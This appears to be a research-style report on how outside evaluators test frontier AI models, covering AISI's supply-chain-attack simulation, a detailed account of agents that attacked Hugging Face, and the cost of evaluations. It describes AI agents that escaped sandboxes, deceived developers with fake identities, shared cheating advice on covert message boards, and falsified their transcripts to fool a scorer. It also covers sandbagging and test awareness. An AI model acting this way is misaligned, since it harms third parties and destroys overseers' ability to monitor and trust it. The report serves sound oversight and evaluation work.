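A simulated internet reduces the danger. Before Astra's release, AISI gave the model a security task in a simulation that also contained software projects outside the task's scope, with the cyber classifiers again turned off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that others rely on. Sol did so in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

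Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The test therefore leaves some doubt about how often Astra would have attacked if a person had said no.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI had ranked the two models in the opposite order, reporting that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. An article by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, gives figures from one simulation, with 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol.

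Both rankings can be right. Serious misbehaviour was rare for either model in OpenAI's simulation of everyday tasks, while AISI set up a situation where attacking outsiders was a tempting way to finish the job. OpenAI's result is somewhat reassuring for office use, but people who maintain open-source software have more reason to worry about AISI's. Neither result measures how likely Astra is to attack somebody in general use, where OpenAI's safeguards should also block many attempts.

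Evaluators have no reliable way to use a result from one setting to predict the result in another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. Reuel added that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

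### Models that notice the test

AISI considers "simulation awareness" the main limitation of its Astra result. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave better in order to pass, or attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so the error could go either way. The same uncertainty applies to the July incident, where AISI found mixed evidence about whether the agent understood that its actions were real.

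Models have become better at recognising tests. In an experimental OpenAI training run reported in September 2025, awareness of being in a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

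Such percentages need careful interpretation, because researchers often measure awareness by what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. A model can also recognize a test and behave as it would have anyway.

A week after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam went further, writing that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

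Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, could hide a dangerous ability. AISI raised the possibility in 2024 and has since compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Until such methods are reliable, a low score on a test of a dangerous skill will be weaker evidence than a high one.

### Can behaviour show that a danger is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators are asking tests to prove things they cannot prove, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests of behaviour are good enough to show that a capability exists or to measure bias. They object to relying on these tests for claims that a hidden and very dangerous property is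 absent.

One paper calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. It also compares the access that 21 laws, policies and similar instruments implicitly require with the access outside evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025, and calls the shortfall the "audit gap". According to the paper, SB 53's claims about catastrophic risk need deeper access than evaluators could get. It rates the EU's Article 55 somewhat better, because special access arrangements could close its gap.

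Seth and Sankarapu propose limiting the weight that laws give to behavioural tests and adding evidence from white-box access. One white-box method is a "probe", a simple detector that researchers train on a model's internal activity. In a study the paper cites, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap left by behavioural tests.

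The argument about identical records is strongest if the model hides its objective every time. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. Its chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving is less than 2 percent if it recognises a fifth of tests, and about 95 percent if it recognises 99 percent of them. Tests of behaviour can therefore remain useful against a model that sometimes recognises them. But the calculation assumes that the model judges each situation separately, and it may recognise all 100 if they share a feature that marks them as tests.

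The claim about what governments demand is also too strong for some laws. SB 53, for example, does not require developers to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu do distinguish what satisfies a law from what would verify the underlying claim, so the gap they describe is best read as a warning not to assume that a compliant company has a safe model. They wrongly suggest that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, and their ratings predate Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators employee-like access.

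People who run evaluations defend them as useful but incomplete evidence. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research group, told NPR that test results are among the best evidence the industry has about how safe its models are. Mallen has doubts about whether results carry over to new settings, but he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not break the rules of their tasks to serve a longer-term goal.

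AISI has published a reassuring result of its own. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part, which reveals little about what they would have done otherwise.

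Many decisions can be made without proof of safety. A developer that learns of a broken safeguard can repair it even if others remain undiscovered. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their defences and to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It could give this advice without knowing exactly how well Astra would perform against a real company.

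AISI took much the same view in 2024. It wrote that independent evaluations could check companies' claims, help developers improve their safeguards and keep governments informed, but that the science was "too nascent" for them to certify a system as safe. Two years later, developers and outside evaluators told NPR that the science was still far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

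### A public tier for American tests

Classified results are also a problem because the public has to trust the government's account of them. Taylor proposes that CAISI publish a public tier of frontier-model evaluations alongside the classified process. Engineers embedded with the developers' teams would build the tests. He compares this to chipmaking, where measurements at each step show where a fault arose, while a test at the end of the line shows only that a wafer has failed. He would start with biodefence, child safety and the provenance of synthetic material, because NIST's consortium already has working communities in those areas.

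Federal agencies could then require suppliers to provide evidence from the public tier, including which constraints were checked, how, and how uncertain the results were. NIST has run a similar programme for cryptographic products since 1995, and Taylor credits it with creating a market for trustworthy ones. Because the government buys so much AI, the requirement would give developers a reason to take part even without mandatory vetting. It would have less influence over models that companies kept for their own use.

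Taylor prefers this to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body that the frontier developers would fund. The body would test models that companies volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that the arrangement would leave the industry in charge of measuring itself.

The usual objection to public tests is that they show adversaries what to evade. Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public, and that people trust them because NIST developed its standards in the open. The comparison only partly works, because a published cipher stays secure as long as its key is secret, while a published test loses value if developers train their models on it or the models learn to recognise it. Some biological questions would also be dangerous to publish. CAISI could instead publish its methods, scores and margins of error but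 keep some questions private, as ARC Prize does with its games. Outsiders could then judge the methods, but they would have to trust CAISI's scoring of the private questions.

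## What did outside investigators learn about the Hugging Face attack, and what could they not check?

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI checking its account of how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face in July. Government institutes mostly test what a model might do, but these researchers were examining what models had already done. Their report is the fullest recent check of this kind, and they are candid about how much they could not see.

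### An attack that began as a test

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specific flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had got in. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran each agent in a "sandbox", an environment that should have cut it off from the internet and from other agents.

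ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and some agents reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

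Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the following day.

### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

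Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July and began their investigation with two days on the company's premises.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript records one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. The investigators pointed out gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the last visit, in mid-August, they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI,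 mainly to have AI agents analyse this text.

Wijk and colleagues checked whether the transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the matches, they estimate that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, and a little over 90 percent of all agent activity on the board. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of an embarrassing group of agents, those agents' messages would have had no match, unless OpenAI had removed the messages too.

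### Where the two reports agree and differ

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published theirs. The two accounts agree on the main facts of the attack, including the dates and the two models responsible. Both also link the attack to the impossible tasks. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22 percent. The agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than two independent reports would provide, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming it was not part of their job.

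The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the group something. Of the 533 agents on the board before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined it, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

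The figure of 1,200 is more reliable than the count of agents that joined the attack. It closely matches the 1,196 transcripts found by a simple text search for the board's address. Deciding which agents had joined the attack took more judgement, and the investigators left much of that kind of work to AI.

The reports differ most on motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to solve the test and inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers, because within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in a forbidden way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting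 the flags they had.

The two accounts of the motive overlap, since fooling the scorer was a way to pass the test, but they suggest different remedies. If the agents broke in to get answers, a developer can hide the answers better, but if they did it to look honest to a scorer, the developer has to protect the records its monitors rely on instead. The timing supports the investigators' reading, because the agents could produce the flags about two days before they broke into Hugging Face. That evidence does not depend on whether the agents' written reasoning was sincere.

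The investigators did not check some of OpenAI's most important claims. OpenAI says that agents had been using improvised message boards since May. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to a test in which agents were doing this, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. The staff took the store offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July, the day before the agents set up the new board. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

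A company has little reason to invent such failures, so the ones in this account are probably real, but an outsider cannot tell whether the list of missed warnings is complete. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate its key findings, but Wijk and colleagues had no remit to examine how OpenAI had responded.

OpenAI also says that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. This claim matters to anyone who uses those products, but the investigators could not test it. They guessed that the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

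### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The date limits excluded the message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The six agreed questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, attempts at concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added a seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

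The investigators could not ask three questions that METR considers important: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

Less than two weeks after the report, a further incident came to light. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited programming wiki as another message board for about two months. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared advice on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that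 executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

The investigators also had no access to the research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done, but could not test whether it would do the same again in a similar situation.

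### Records that the agents had falsified

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Some found a way to make a transcript show one command while the agent ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. One transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

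The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, and saw no agent use the method to hide anything important. But a more skilful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript, and the automated search missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified its record.

The message board may have been altered too. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages, because the agents they observed tried to delete some and failed. But they could not check the days when agents had the most power to change messages, because those days were out of scope. This limit also weakened the evidence about the period that OpenAI did let them study.

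### One of the models read the evidence

The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days. Semafor estimates that the transcripts were as long as roughly 10,000 novels, so each investigator would have had to read more than 500 novels a day. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left a lot of data out of an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

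Sol's summaries also tended to take the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

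The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They could have checked its work with a model from another company, although OpenAI might not have let its confidential transcripts leave the company. Wijk and colleagues say that an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had.

### Was the investigation independent?

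OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text, and they said it had not. One note marks the removal of details about how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others.

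The investigators admit that they felt some pressure to be tactful, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This pressure affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for being forthcoming and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thinks that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Nolan reports that he compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which somebody has already destroyed the wreckage and investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal objects that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to keep its access. He wants dozens of people with no such relationship to investigate for as long as they need.

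Wildeford is right about the time and about who set the terms, but his comparison is too harsh about the evidence. OpenAI locked the research model away but did not say it had destroyed it, and most of the transcripts survived. The investigators were also able to publish a different motive from the one OpenAI gave, despite the terms. Their findings about what agents did on the message board that week deserve a good deal of confidence, but are much less useful for judging OpenAI's conduct, which the investigators were not there to examine.

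According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, for reasons still in dispute, had helped investigate the attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. It has not done so, and METR was among the four assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements in November.

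### Finding the root cause

The day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how to respond to such incidents. Companies would keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. A root-cause investigation would establish what happened, trace the behaviour to the training and conditions that produced it, and determine whether the company's planned fixes would work.

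The table compares the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, with what happened in August.

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the research model |
| Examine complete transcripts | Most of the activity on the main message board, for about one week |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
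| Remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes address the cause | Out of scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI's report contains a lead for such an investigation. The research model was in training while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. If agents that used the board did better at their tasks, training may have reinforced their use of it. Investigators could search the training data to see how often this happened, then train a version of the model without those examples. If that version did not use the board, this would be strong evidence that the examples had caused the behavior. The experiment could be expensive, and a company might be reluctant to let outsiders see so much of its training data.

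METR acknowledges how long a full investigation takes and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. The August report is a good example of a narrower investigation. Investigating every case in full would be impractical, since METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies by May.

OpenAI's November agreements may provide some of the missing access. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months, with access to relevant training data and earlier versions of models. It will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones points out that METR's work will be narrower than the assessment it proposed in October. METR is also investigating Anthropic's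 incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Outside investigators can begin only after someone outside the company learns of the incident. OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki by saying that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events, and promised to publish its own framework. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that the law should require companies to disclose the next incident.

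## How much computing does an independent check need?

Outside investigators with access to a model still have to pay for the computing to test it. For most tests, they pay for calls to a model that runs on someone else's chips. This can cost a few dollars for one task, or more than $200,000 for many attempts at very hard ones. A tester who spends too little may underestimate what the model can do, because it can fail a task by running out of budget. Owning chips is useful mainly to people who have a copy of the model's weights or want to train a model.

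### What a test costs

Models read and write text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word, and developers charge outside users by the token. The cost of a test is therefore roughly:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

The price in this formula is an average. Developers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and an agent that takes many steps may reread its earlier work at each step.

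Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), tested nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000. An average run used about 115,000 tokens and cost about $1.84, or roughly $16 per million tokens.

Other evaluators set a limit in dollars, so the most they can spend is easy to work out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, did this when testing models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. All were unsolved when Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt per problem, with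 at most $300 and 72 hours. Running one model once on all 68 problems should therefore cost no more than $20,400 (68 × $300).

The run with GPT-6 Astra cost more than that. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that the software recorded as reaching the $300 limit actually cost $545 to $572. About 65 attempts reached it, for a total of more than $35,000, although Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the run at roughly $20,000. They corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the real prices. However, the model received the wrong cost figures as it worked, which may have changed how it paced itself.

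For another set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI limits tokens instead of dollars. *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes four runs per problem, each with up to a million output tokens. With 50 problems, that is at most 200 million output tokens, or $6,000 at an illustrative price of $30 per million, plus the cost of the input. A token limit allows every model the same amount of output, unlike a dollar limit, which lets a cheaper model write more.

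The cost of a check can vary greatly with the model. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that one programming task in HAL cost from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the cost of attempts capped at 50 million tokens. The security company Irregular, which took part in the same study, capped its attempts at 1,000 turns.

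| Evaluation | What the money bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős set, official run | One model, 68 problems, one attempt each | At most $20,400 as planned |
| Erdős set, all attempts with Astra | Repeated attempts, many with larger budgets | Over $220,000 |
| HAL, whole project | 21,730 runs | About $40,000 |
| HAL, one typical agent | One run on each of seven sets of tasks | About $800 |
| HAL, most expensive single run | 165 general-assistant tasks | $2,829 |
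| AISI cyber task | One attempt | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| Irregular cyber task | One attempt | Under $1 to nearly $100 |

These figures are hard to compare. If AISI's most expensive attempt used all 50 million tokens, it cost at most $1.20 per million, compared with $16 in HAL. Discounts for text that a model has recently processed may explain part of the difference. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) uses one method of counting tokens to recalculate the cost of 58,197 attempts from HAL's records, because inconsistent accounting can distort comparisons between agents.

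The formula also leaves out the cost of staff and of analysing the results. Staff needed five months to build AISI's Zero Energy network, and analysis took most of the $400,000 in credits that the Hugging Face investigators used. For a routine test, the calls to the model are probably not the largest expense.

### When a failure means the budget ran out

Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems within the $300 limit. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different software, and Astra solved five problems in all.

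| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns how small the largest number in a set can be if all of the set's subsets have different sums. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about it during the official run for $405, which was possible only because of the pricing mistake. With the intended limit, Epoch would have recorded a failure and had no reason to think another $105 would have changed the result.

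More money often made no difference. Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems without solving any. The cost per solved problem was about $10,000 for the official run at the planned limit and about $44,000 for all the attempts together. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the additional attempts are not a benchmark result, because budgets, software and the number of attempts varied. The additional attempts show that a larger budget can reveal more ability, but not how much more per dollar.

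In some of Astra's failures, the model may have found the right argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. The translation can be very long. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

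By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This does not show that Astra could have solved them with a larger budget, but it does show that the two solutions in September understated what AI could do within two months.

### Curves of score against budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of budgets more systematically at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five sets of tasks, and added earlier results from two cyber tests. For each budget, they calculated the average score that the attempts had reached by that point, so the resulting curve never falls. With this method, one long run also gives the results for all smaller budgets, provided that the model would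 not have paced its work differently on a smaller budget.

The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from what evaluators usually allow (or the top of the usual range) to the larger budget in the study.

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
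| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budget is clearly too small for some tests and adequate for others. The gain from a larger budget on FrontierMath is uncertain, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems and some models gained much more than others. On that test, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while newer ones generally kept improving. A small fixed budget may therefore most understate the abilities of the newest models, whose dangers are least familiar.

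The gains also depend on what the tester tells the model. In half of the attempts, the tester told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again, up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but less so for making a pathogen, where someone may need a laboratory to find out that the instructions were wrong.

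The token limit has a large effect on results in cyber tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates time horizons like METR's, but for a success rate of 80 percent. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimate for the leading models rose from about 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes an expert about 12 hours. The increase itself is easier to trust, since longer tasks generally need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work.

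Each further gain in the success rate takes more computing than the last. In AISI's earlier cyber study, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would require a total of 100 million tokens. The pattern cannot continue past 100 percent, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest it may not hold for all software tasks.

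An evaluator with less computing is more likely to report that a dangerous ability is absent. A developer that wanted to stay below a safety threshold could get the same result by choosing a small computing budget, and SB 53 does not require the developer's public summary to state that budget. A model's failure on a test is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also shows that the score had stopped rising with more computing.

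Small budgets still have uses. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer estimate how long a task they can handle. McFadyen and colleagues point out that low-compute results indicate what attackers with few resources could do, while high-compute results are more relevant to well-funded attackers. Publishing results across the full range of budgets serves both purposes.

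AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra computing still lets a model solve harder tasks. Irregular suggests also calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. An evaluator who stops where the cost per success is lowest may miss tasks that a determined attacker would pay more to complete.

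### The price of certainty

Results can vary between runs even with a large budget, so an evaluator also has to repeat the test. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step takeover of a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. No model has finished with a limit below 30 million, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported no successes.

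If a model completes an attack in three of ten runs, its estimated success rate is 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method for small samples, runs from about 11 to 60 percent, so the model might succeed only about one time in nine, or more than half the time.

The number of runs needed for a more precise estimate is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

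Here p is the expected success rate and m is the margin of error. With a rate of 30 percent and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.0025, or about 320 runs. A margin of 10 points would require about 80 runs, because halving the margin takes four times as many.

At 100 million tokens each, 320 runs would use up to 32 billion tokens, nearly 13 times as many as the whole HAL project. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's harder Zero Energy network cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that rate, 320 runs would cost about $54,000 and take almost seven months if done one after another. To finish in two weeks, an evaluator would have to keep about 15 runs going at once, each with its own copy of the network, and the developer would have to allow that much traffic.

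Whether the extra precision is worth the money depends on the claim. If a developer said that Mythos Preview could not take over a network like this one, a single genuine success would refute it. Ten runs would not be enough to check a claim that the model succeeds less than half the time, and they are too few for many comparisons. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, but about a quarter of the time, two equally capable models would show a gap at least as large as the one between the two versions.

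AISI can get more information from each run, even an unfinished one, by counting completed steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, a model that reliably completes 22 steps and then gets stuck is much less dangerous than its average suggests.

More runs would also not show how the model performs with a larger token budget. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so 320 runs with that limit would give a precise success rate for that limit only. For the same 32 billion tokens, AISI could make 32 runs of a billion tokens each, which would reveal more about what the model can do but give a much less precise success rate. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, that the earlier one had failed. An evaluator may therefore have to repeat a test when a developer updates a model, even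 if its name stays the same.

Checking claims about rare failures takes the most repetition. An evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. At AISI's average of $10 per cyber attempt, that would cost $300,000, though testing with short questions would cost far less. The result would apply only to situations like those tested.

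### Saving money with fewer tasks

Evaluators can save money by running only part of a test. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts had solved, since very easy and very hard tasks do little to distinguish agents. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks and left the ranking of agents largely intact. With the best selection methods, about 90 percent of pairs of agents stayed in the right order even when the agents used unfamiliar harnesses.

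The smaller tests were much less reliable for estimating the score on the full test. They may be good enough to check a developer's claim that one model outperforms another, but not a claim that a model scores 62 percent or remains below a danger threshold. The method also discards tasks that almost no earlier model could solve, although success on one of those may be the first sign of a new dangerous ability. It would have discarded all 68 Erdős problems, because nobody had solved any of them.

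### When a checker needs chips

An evaluator can run all of these tests without owning an AI chip, because the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's hardware. The evaluator needs only ordinary computers for the harness and the tasks. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines (rented shares of ordinary servers) and cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

Chips become useful when the evaluator has the model's weights. Suppose a developer publishes a model with 1.05 trillion weights, which take up about 1,050 gigabytes at one byte each. A common type of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so the model doesn't fit. Two servers have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves about 230 gigabytes for the text the model is processing. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, the 16 chips would cost $32 an hour, or about $770 a day.

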